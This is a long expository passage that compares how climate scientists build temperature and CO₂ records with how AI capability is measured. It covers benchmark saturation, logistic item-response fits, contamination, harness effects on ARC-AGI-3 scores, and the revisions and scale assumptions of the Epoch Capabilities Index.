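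Other revisions have had little effect on the estimates. Forster and colleagues estimate warming of 1.26 °C for 2016–2025, with a range of 1.13 to 1.36 °C. This is 0.18 °C more than the newest versions of the datasets show for 2011–2020, which puts that earlier decade at 1.08 °C, 0.01 °C below the figure in the IPCC's 2021 assessment. For 2025 alone, they estimate 1.39 °C, plus or minus 0.13 °C. They took the width of these ranges from the IPCC because the full set of alternative histories is regularly updated for only one of the datasets.

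The size of the range depends partly on the starting point. Much of the uncertainty about how far the planet has warmed comes from uncertainty about nineteenth-century temperatures, which carries into every later figure when researchers measure warming from that period. The groups' curves lie close together in recent decades if they share a reference period of 1961–1990, but spread apart if the reference period is 1850–1900, even though the recent readings are the same.

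### How independent the groups are

Morice and colleagues compared HadCRUT5 with several other temperature series and found them "remarkably consistent" in the global mean. The others generally lie within HadCRUT5's uncertainty range. The series differ most in the southern hemisphere and in the early decades, where data are sparse and the method of filling gaps matters more.

The agreement is good evidence, but there are fewer independent checks than there are groups. In that comparison, NASA and NOAA used the same station data and the same ocean dataset. Berkeley Earth used an older version of the Hadley Centre's ocean data, and Cowtan and Way's series was HadCRUT4 with the gaps filled. The global series therefore rested on two main families of ocean adjustments. Both start from largely the same archive of ships' reports, so a mistake in those reports would affect both.

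The cold spell may have remained in the early ocean data for so long because the ocean datasets share the same error, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it. Comparing land and sea temperatures did reveal it, because weather stations and ships' buckets have little in common. An outside check is therefore stronger evidence when it uses different instruments than when it reprocesses the same readings with another program.

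### Whether a global average means anything physically

Essex, McKitrick and Andresen (2007) argue in *Does a Global Temperature Exist?* that no physically meaningful global temperature exists, and that "warming" is therefore ill-defined for the Earth as a whole.

Their argument starts from the difference between extensive and intensive quantities. Mass and energy are extensive, meaning that two bodies together have the sum of their separate amounts. Temperature is intensive, so two cups of water at 40 °C do not make 80 °C. The sum of two temperatures therefore means nothing, and dividing it by two doesn't change that. The climate is also not in equilibrium, so it has no single temperature that the average could estimate.

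Physics does not prescribe an averaging rule either, they continue, and different rules can give opposite trends. Their example is a glass of ice water at 2 °C next to a cup of coffee at 33 °C, in a room at 20 °C. The water warms and the coffee cools until both are at 20 °C. Essex and colleagues apply four rules: the simple mean, the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), the root mean square, and the fourth root of the average fourth power, which is relevant to heat radiation. Every rule gives 20 °C at the end, so whether the pair "warmed" depends on where each rule starts. These are the starting values, calculated once from the Celsius readings and once from kelvins with the result converted back:

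| Rule | From Celsius readings | From kelvins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 3.8 °C | 16.7 °C |
| Simple mean | 17.5 °C | 17.5 °C |
| Root mean square | 23.4 °C | 17.9 °C |
| Fourth-power mean | 27.7 °C | 18.7 °C |

The pair warms under the first two rules and cools under the other two when temperatures are in Celsius, but it warms under all four in kelvins. Squares and reciprocals make sense only on a scale with a true zero, which Celsius lacks. *Does a Global Temperature Exist?* (2007), a reply by the climate scientist Rasmus Benestad on RealClimate, makes the same objection to the geometric mean, another of the alternative averages.

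A weaker form of the objection still holds. With coffee at 36 °C, the simple mean rises from 19 to 20 °C while the fourth-power mean falls from 20.5 to 20 °C, even when calculated in kelvins. Averaging rules can give opposite trends when one part of a system warms, another cools, and the two changes nearly cancel. Essex and colleagues accept that all reasonable rules would give the same direction of change if every place changed in that direction, but they say this never happens on the real Earth. Over the long term, however, the Earth comes close. Morice and colleagues' maps show one area of long-term cooling, south of Greenland and Iceland, and a rule would have to give that area enormous weight for the global average to fall.

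Benestad's main reply is that averaging temperatures makes it easier to test for a change that all regions share. Carbon dioxide affects surface temperatures everywhere, while much of the local variation is unrelated from one region to another, so averaging cancels much of that variation and keeps the shared part. On this view, an indicator needs no deep physical justification as long as it responds to the thing under study.

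The arithmetic mean is easy to interpret, since an area-weighted mean anomaly of 1.26 °C is the expected change at a randomly chosen point on the Earth's surface. This definition doesn't require the planet to have a single temperature. Essex and colleagues do show that the average cannot explain a local event such as a glacier melting, which depends on the temperature at the glacier.

The average is also a poor measure of heat. Science of Doom's *why global mean surface temperature should be relegated* (2010) argues for using the heat content of the oceans, a more direct measure of how much the planet is warming. Heat is an extensive quantity, so it can be added up without the difficulties of averaging temperatures. The ocean takes up about 91% of the heat that the Earth gains, and Forster and colleagues estimate that the whole planet gained heat at an average rate of 0.40 watts per square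 metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 in 2006–2025. Heat measurements therefore also show a warming planet. But the heat inventory in their assessment goes back only to 1971, so it can't replace a temperature record that starts in the 1850s.

### Air temperature and the land-and-ocean blend

Goodman (2016), in *Are land + sea temperature averages meaningful?*, complains that researchers give little thought to what a mixture of air and water temperatures means, and that the mixture does not measure heat at the surface. It does not, for the reasons above, but researchers do have a reason for using it, mostly a practical one.

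The temperature record uses water temperature at sea and air temperature on land, although air temperature everywhere would be a more natural choice. Sun-heated decks distort ships' daytime air readings, so researchers mostly rely on night readings. Fewer ships now report air temperature, while buoys and satellites supply plenty of data on the water. Over long periods, air and water temperatures should change by similar amounts because air and water exchange heat at the surface.

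Sea surface water and the air above it may not warm by exactly the same amount. In climate models, the air warms slightly faster. The published observations blend air temperature over land with water temperature at sea, so a model's global air temperature rises a little more than they do. Comparing the two directly could make the model seem to exaggerate the warming. A fair comparison uses the model's water temperature wherever the observers used water temperature. Climate scientists call the air-only measure global surface air temperature (GSAT) and the blend global mean surface temperature (GMST). Forster and colleagues report warming as GMST. A long record could use either measure, but switching between them partway through would create a false jump.

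### The Keeling curve

The carbon dioxide (CO₂) record needs much less construction than the temperature record. Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began continuous measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in March 1958, when the air held about 313 parts per million (ppm). Forster and colleagues put the global average for 2025 at 425.6 ± 0.4 ppm. One station can show the long-term rise well because winds mix CO₂ through the atmosphere. The observatory sits about 3,400 metres up on an island volcano, and its scientists leave out hours when volcanic gas or air from the forests below disturbs the readings.

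The Keeling curve records the mole fraction of CO₂ in dry air, which is the number of CO₂ molecules divided by the number of all molecules after water vapour is removed. A reading of 420 ppm means 420 CO₂ molecules in every million molecules of dry air. Without drying, the reading would depend on humidity, and the same air would read about 412 ppm if water vapour made up 2% of the molecules. Unlike the mass of CO₂ in a cubic metre, the mole fraction stays the same when air expands or cools. Because it is a ratio of two counts, its scale has equal steps, and zero means no CO₂.

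The calibration starts with a manometer, an instrument for measuring pressure, at NOAA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Technicians fill a vessel of known volume with dry air and measure its pressure and temperature. They then freeze out the CO₂, separate it from the other gases that freeze with it, let it evaporate into a much smaller vessel, and measure again. The gas law gives the number of molecules in each vessel, up to a constant that cancels:

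$$x = \frac{P_2V_2/T_2}{P_1V_1/T_1}.$$

Here $P$, $V$ and $T$ are pressure, volume and temperature in kelvins, with subscript 1 for the air and 2 for the CO₂. Small corrections allow for real gases not following the law exactly.

Measuring with the manometer is too slow to do every hour on a mountain. The laboratory instead uses it to assign values to a small set of cylinders of air, uses those to assign values to further cylinders, and sends some of these to the stations. Each station has an analyser that measures how strongly a sample of air absorbs infrared light, and it periodically switches from outside air to the cylinders. If a cylinder known to hold 420.0 ppm reads 420.6, the analyser is reading 0.6 too high, so an outside reading of 426.6 means about 426.0. The station can replace the analyser without breaking the record because the old and new instruments are both calibrated against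 the cylinders. The concentrations in the cylinders might drift too, so the laboratory rechecks them with the manometer.

Errors in the manometer measurements affect every measurement calibrated from them. NOAA found that it had used a slightly wrong value in the correction for real gases and that the manometer's materials had been absorbing a little CO₂. The corrected scale, which the World Meteorological Organization calls X2019, gives values for recent years about 0.18 ppm higher than the previous scale, X2007. According to Forster and colleagues, CO₂ rose by 15.6 ppm between 2019 and 2025, or about 2.6 ppm a year, so the revision equals less than a month of growth. Laboratories can recalculate old readings because they know which cylinders each reading depended on. Forster and colleagues converted the older part of their series so that no step appears where the scales meet.

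Mauna Loa erupted on 27 November 2022, and lava cut the observatory's road and power line. Measurements stopped until December, when scientists resumed them on Maunakea, another high volcano about 34 km to the north. NOAA's monthly series uses readings from Maunakea until early July 2023 and from Mauna Loa after that. The switch lacked the long overlap that the climate monitoring principles recommend, but the air at the new site was similar, and its readings used the same calibration scale.

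Other records would reveal a serious error in the Keeling curve. Scripps and NOAA have each measured CO2 independently at Mauna Loa since 1974, and their monthly averages usually agree within a few tenths of a ppm. Measurements at the South Pole, which began in 1957, show a much smaller seasonal cycle but the same long-term rise. These records provide a more independent check on the air samples than on the calibration scale, because many laboratories around the world rely on NOAA's cylinders of reference gas.

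Keeping the records comparable also depends on continued funding. A funding shortage interrupted Keeling's measurements for a few months in 1964. In 2025 the US administration proposed a budget that would end funding for the NOAA laboratory that runs the Mauna Loa observatory and maintains the calibration scale. Other stations could partly fill the gap if one station closed, but losing the calibration laboratory would weaken the link between past and future readings at many stations. Forster and colleagues warned in June 2026 that public funding decisions and geopolitics threaten the monitoring of several climate indicators, and that tracking them consistently depends on coordinating bodies such as the Global Climate Observing System.

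### Restating the first premise

The Keeling curve comes close to the original premise, since it follows one defined quantity at essentially one place. The temperature record does not, because its global figure depends on a choice of averaging rule, a blend of air and water temperatures, estimates for places without data, and corrections for the buckets once used to sample seawater. The premise should say that *scientists measure warming with a figure they construct from readings in a fixed unit, using public steps that others can repeat and correct*.

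The HadCRUT temperature record is built with a statistical model, and its past values change when the method improves, so neither is a reason to dismiss an AI index. But researchers can go back to old logbooks, correct a mistake and recompute the temperature record because a degree meant the same to a ship's officer in 1880 as it does to a buoy designer today. An AI index needs scores that are similarly comparable over time before revisions can make it more accurate.

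## Why single AI benchmarks stop measuring

Researchers build AI indices from benchmark scores, which must lie between 0% and 100%, although capability has no such limits. If one model answers every question correctly and a later model could also answer much harder questions, both score 100%.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

Most benchmarks have a few easy questions, a few very hard ones, and many in between. When models are weak, an improvement lets them answer only a few more of the easiest questions, so the score barely rises. It rises quickly as models become able to answer the questions in the middle, then slowly again when only the hardest are left.

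Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this pattern with a logistic curve:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the score, and $C$ and $D$ are the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope $a$ is large and the score rises steeply within a narrow range of capability. If they range from easy to very hard, $a$ is small and the score rises gradually. Ho and colleagues chose this shape partly because benchmark scores had roughly followed it over time and as developers used more computing power.

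A small gain in capability raises the score $s$ by $a\,s(1-s)$ times that gain. The multiplier is $0.25a$ at a score of 50% and about $0.01a$ at 99%, so the same gain raises the score 1/25 as much. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 91%.

Chance also makes capability harder to estimate as scores approach 100%. On a test of $n$ questions, a score of $s$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. Dividing this by $as(1-s)$, the rate at which the score rises with capability when the slope is $a$, gives the standard error in capability, $1/(a\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)})$. With 100 questions and a slope of 4, that error is 0.05 units of capability at a score of 50% and 0.25 units at 99%.

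Epoch AI's data on OTIS Mock AIME, the set of competition problems, show how uneven the steps of a raw score can be:

| Model | Release | Epoch index | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.8 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 149.6 | 91% |

The score rose by 1.4 percentage points per index point between the first two models, 6.1 between the next two and 2.0 between the last two. Part of the jump in late 2024 was real, because o1 was among the first models to reason at length before answering and the index also rose fastest then. But the raw score exaggerates both the jump and the slowdown after it. The comparison is slightly circular, because Epoch AI uses the same logistic curve to compute the index, although 38 other benchmarks also contribute.

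### How long a test lasts

Solving the formula for capability gives

$$C - D = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The logarithm is −2.197 at a score of 10% and 2.197 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes $4.39/a$ units of capability.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of frontier models has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. At 0.55 units a year, scores on a test with slope $a$ take about $8/a$ years to go from 10% to 90%, which is two years for a slope of 4 and four years for a slope of 2. These slopes are illustrative but realistic. Epoch AI's estimate that benchmarks saturate within one to three years corresponds to slopes between about 8 and 2.7, and the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on OTIS Mock AIME imply a slope of nearly 6.

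Designers can extend a benchmark's life by making it harder. If the best model scores 1% at release and the slope is 4, the frontier needs about a year to reach 10% and two more to reach 90%, but the test barely registers progress during that first year. Designers can also include a wider range of difficulty, which lowers the slope. Halving the slope doubles the benchmark's life but also doubles the error in the capability estimate, and restoring the original precision takes four times as many questions.

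A series of narrow benchmarks would saturate in quick succession even if AI progressed at a constant pace. Ho and colleagues warn against concluding from such a series that progress has sped up, because people looking at ordinary benchmarks know neither their slopes nor how far apart their difficulties are.

### How common saturation is

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has made the most systematic attempt to measure saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but still below that level, they call it stagnation, which better models may end. In slides of the same title (2026), Akhtar and Reuel give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual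 puzzles on which models were stuck until developers found better methods.

The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, between one month and nine and a half years old. Most came from developers' own reports on their models, and the researchers added others to cover more kinds of test. For each benchmark they compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

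$SE$ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The saturation index $S$ is near 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with chance variation, and near 0 when the gap is comparatively large. $S$ was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which is high or very high saturation by the study's definition.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. A few benchmarks in the sample are enormous, so to stop them from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. The formula therefore treats MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, as if it had about 22. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on this test, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, or "very high". With all 500 questions in the formula, the standard error would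 be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

The index also covers only half of the study's own definition, because it doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench, a test regularly updated with new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, so it has stagnated rather than saturated. Outdated leaderboards bias the index in the opposite direction. Many lack the newest models, and an abandoned one can show a wide spread of scores even though current models would score close together. "About half" is reasonable only as a rough estimate.

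A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant, but the effect of age is clearer after controlling for other features. The effect of size is partly built in, because the formula for saturation includes the number of questions. It is still useful to designers, because a longer test can separate models that a shorter one cannot.

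Several supposed protections made no reliable difference:

- *Private test sets*, which keep the questions out of public view. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.
- *Open-ended answers* in place of multiple choice. The sample has about 30 benchmarks of each kind, so this result is more solid.
- *Several languages.* Multilingual tests were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
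- *Avoiding templates*, so that questions don't all follow the same pattern.

Tests written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as one that had long stayed unsaturated. But by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

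The premise that each benchmark stops separating the best models within a few years is a little too strong, since almost half of the tests older than five years had not saturated by the study's measure. The premise also applies only to the best models, and a test that no longer separates them can still rank small, cheap ones.

### A slow case and a fast one

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026. Lee guessed that saturation might begin a year or two after that. The test has 2,500 questions, and in the saturation study its top five models spanned 11.4 points, which gave it an index of only 0.22.

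Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. This test puts a model into small puzzle games without instructions. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and on 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model.

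The scoring rule accounts for some of this steepness. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that finishes every level but takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. If the next three models each halve the number of actions, they score 4%, 16% and 64%. Without the squaring, the four scores would be 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The rule can't explain the whole rise, because models also finished levels that earlier ones had never solved. But it does make the raw scores an unreliable measure of the pace of AI progress. They also aren't comparable with scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which don't count actions.

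### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Scores can also level off because the test contains mistakes. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, covers subjects from history to astronomy. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so Lee estimates that a model can legitimately score at most around 93%. Random guessing earns 25%, so the usable range runs from 25% to 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which covers 90% of that range. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

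Mistakes are harder to spot in a programming benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check the fixes. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. A plateau on such a benchmark may therefore come from the tests rather than the models. Unlike saturation, this fault can be repaired. Anyone who has kept the models' answers can correct the tests and rescore them, much as climate scientists correct a station record.

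The same audit found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the benchmark's software projects in training. Researchers call this contamination, and it raises a score without any gain in capability. If a model would score 50% without contamination but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it scores 60%. On a test with a slope of 4, that looks like about two months of frontier progress. A constant amount of contamination would have little effect on a trend, but contamination that grows with each generation of training data makes progress look faster than it is.

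Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation, but developers can still train a model on similar ones. Claude Opus 5 was the first ARC-AGI-3 record-holder developed after the format became public. ARC Prize credits its score to better reasoning, while The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on puzzles of the same type. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This suggests that part of the jump was specific to ARC-AGI-3, though one private test can't establish whether Anthropic trained the model on similar puzzles.

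### The software around the model

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test set-up. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves 36% of the OTIS problems when it answers directly and 78% when it can first use up to 32,000 tokens to reason.

On ARC-AGI-3, the set-up even changed which model was ahead. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, and the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI reran the test with two of its own settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises older material when space runs out. The score rose to 38.3%, above Opus 5's 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*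 (2026) reports that with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that harnesses built for the benchmark should be ruled out, but that general settings any customer can use are fair if developers report them along with the cost. Ruling out custom harnesses makes sense because a high score with one may not carry over to other games. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

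GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, which ARC Prize measured with a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has almost no room left to measure improvement with the adapter, but still has plenty with the Standard harness.

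The Standard harness is the better choice for a long-run record, because a change of harness partway through would look like a change in the models. But as developers train models to work with new kinds of memory, a fixed harness without them will understate what people can get out of those models. Someone would have to run the old and new harnesses side by side for a while and measure the difference, as the climate monitoring principles require when a station changes its thermometer.

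### Whether new tests can simply replace old ones

Climate scientists also replace their instruments. Replacing MMLU with Humanity's Last Exam is comparable if the two tests overlap, meaning that some models get informative scores on both.

AI tests often fail the second condition. In the data behind Epoch AI's chart of three mathematics tests, only five models took both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second. These scores are near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other, where a few lucky answers or faulty questions greatly change the estimated capability. The next pair, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, is better. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 84% on the first and 10% on the second.

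The ARC-AGI series has the same weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on the first two versions and 7.8% on the third. Weather services can run two thermometers side by side whenever they choose, because both work at today's temperatures. Benchmark designers usually write a harder test because the old one no longer distinguishes the best models, and by then the best period for an overlap has passed. To get a useful overlap, they would need to release the new test while the best models still score around 50% on the old one, and keep running both. Otherwise, researchers have to link the two tests through others of intermediate difficulty, and each extra link adds error.

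## Indices that join many benchmarks

Examiners use item response theory to compare pupils who sat different exams. It is a family of statistical models that estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pupils' answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. If any index can turn short-lived tests into a long record, it is probably this one, so it is a fair test of the premise that no such index keeps a fixed meaning for long.

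### How the index links tests

The ECI uses the same logistic curve that describes single benchmarks, with one capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. A model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, since $\ln(0.27/0.73) \approx -1$, so the two models are about 3 units apart.

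Now suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 88% |

B is 3 units above A on the easy test, and C is 3 units above B on the hard one. C is therefore 6 units above A, although A and C have no test in common. That comparison depends entirely on B's scores. If leaked answers had raised B's score on the easy test from 73% to 88%, B's true lead over A would be 2 units, and C's would be 5.

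In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and one shared model is not enough to work out both the difficulty and the slope of a new test. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had taken every test. Epoch AI used a consistent set-up for its own test runs, but the set-ups behind scores from outside sources varied.

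The fitted curve explained about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is a good fit for a method that gives each model a single number, but a 10-point error on one benchmark can easily reverse the order of two similar models.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian method, which finds many sets of values that are plausible given the benchmark scores instead of one best set. Each model's published score is the average across those sets, with a range that contains the middle 90% of them. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, and Globaia, a website that charts the index, reported more than 50 by November.

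### Two AI models as fixed points

Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because they depend on the gap between capability and difficulty, which stays the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The scores therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so whoever builds the index has to choose both.

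Ho and colleagues did it with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses two models instead, much as the Celsius scale used freezing and boiling water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20\,\frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}.$$

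At launch, the upper anchor was GPT-5 with medium reasoning. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member said they roughly planned to try to keep both anchors as new benchmarks arrived. Because the zero is arbitrary, the index is an interval scale at best.

The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and the ranges for other models generally widen with distance from them. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the range is 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1, 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026), and 101.7 to 114.1 for LLaMA-65B (February 2023). Temperature series likewise diverge outside their shared reference period.

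### How old scores change

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. GPT-4 is a good example because it has no adjustable reasoning settings. Its score was 125.0 in Ho and colleagues' data (converted to the ECI scale), 125.7 in another early edition, and 126.2 in September 2026.

The same conversion works for other models, with GPT-5's high reasoning setting taken as 150:

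| Model | Founding data, converted | September 2026 | 90% range, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

Most scores moved by less than two points, and only Claude Opus 4's old value lies outside its later range. But o1 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 in the original data and is slightly behind it now, so the index cannot reliably rank models with close scores.

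Some of these changes come from a new scoring rule rather than new data. Aigazine reported that Epoch AI now takes the best result across all of a model's settings instead of scoring each setting separately. GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 at its high setting in Epoch AI's earlier edition and 141.1 in September 2026. The new rule may favour recent models, because the best of several results tends to be higher than a single one, and older models often had only one setting.

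An error in the estimated capability of either anchor model stretches or shrinks the whole scale. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 0 on the underlying scale, GPT-5 is at 2, and a newer model is at 3. With the two anchors fixed at 130 and 150, the newer model scores 160. If new results lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 1.9, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the newer model rises to 161.6, even though it has not changed.

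Revisions of one or two points are small compared with the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The move from HadCRUT4 to HadCRUT5 changed the estimate of recent warming by a larger proportion. But that revision corrected readings in a fixed unit, whereas a point on the ECI is one twentieth of Epoch AI's current estimate of the gap between two AI models.

People can also mistake a switch between model versions for a revised score. Globaia's chart starts at 122 for "GPT-4 in March 2023", four points below Epoch AI's figure. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9 in Epoch AI's table, so the chart probably shows that version under the earlier date.

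### An index that starts again with each version

Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes another well-known composite, the Intelligence Index, which averages results from several evaluations. Within one version, the average is easier to understand than the ECI because it requires no estimated difficulties or slopes. But the scale changes whenever the company replaces some of the tests. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 when version 4.3 came out in September 2026. A graph that put its new score next to another model's old one would show a false decline.

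The company could repair the break by running older models on the new set of tests. A model with scores on both versions also gives a rough conversion, but subtracting eight points from every score would not be adequate, since the new tests may affect weak and strong models differently. Globaia used the Intelligence Index until November 2026, when it switched to the ECI because version 5 of the index covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

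The premise that indices do not keep their meaning for long therefore holds for the published scores of the Intelligence Index, which cannot show the pace of progress across a change of version. The ECI puts old and new models on one scale every time Epoch AI recalculates it, but it is harder to establish whether that scale has equal steps.

### Whether the steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in proportion to the score.

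Lewis objects that the steps come from the curve that Epoch AI chose. The logistic curve is conventional, but other S-shaped curves are possible. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one test. These are the gains in capability under three different curves, each in its own units:

| Assumed curve | From 50% to 73% | From 73% to 88% | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $s = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | Steady |
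| $s = 1-\exp(-e^{x})$ | 0.64 | 0.48 | Slowing |
| $s = \exp(-e^{-x})$ | 0.79 | 0.90 | Speeding up |

It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which row is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data as well as the logistic curve (0.868 against 0.864 on the same measure of fit). On a straight line, the gains in this example are 23 and 15 percentage points, so progress seems to slow by about a third.

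This is a serious problem for anyone comparing two or three consecutive models. It matters less over several years, because the frontier passes through one test after another. If every test has the same kind of distortion, the error repeats with each test instead of building up. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture. He points out that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the graph would look much the same if it ignored the size of the gaps between models.

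His more damaging point is that the method assumes every benchmark follows a logistic curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape of curve, the scores would establish only the order of the models. Equal spacing across the whole scale therefore depends on all the benchmarks sharing the logistic shape, which real benchmarks fit with varying accuracy.

Even if the assumption is correct, a point on the ECI does not have the same effect on every test. Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A gain of ten points therefore multiplies a model's odds of success by $e^{2.1}$, or about 8, on ARC-AGI and by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2, on WeirdML. If all benchmarks had the same slope, one point would always multiply the odds by the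 same amount. This special case of item response theory, called the Rasch model, would give the unit a definite meaning. However, researchers would have to discard many benchmarks to meet this condition, and the unit would still measure success at benchmark questions rather than capability.

METR's time horizons, which use a separate set of tasks, provide a partial check. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of those horizons well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. This agreement shows that the two measures track much the same thing. It is weaker evidence that the steps are equal, because METR also fits a logistic curve.

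### One number for several skills

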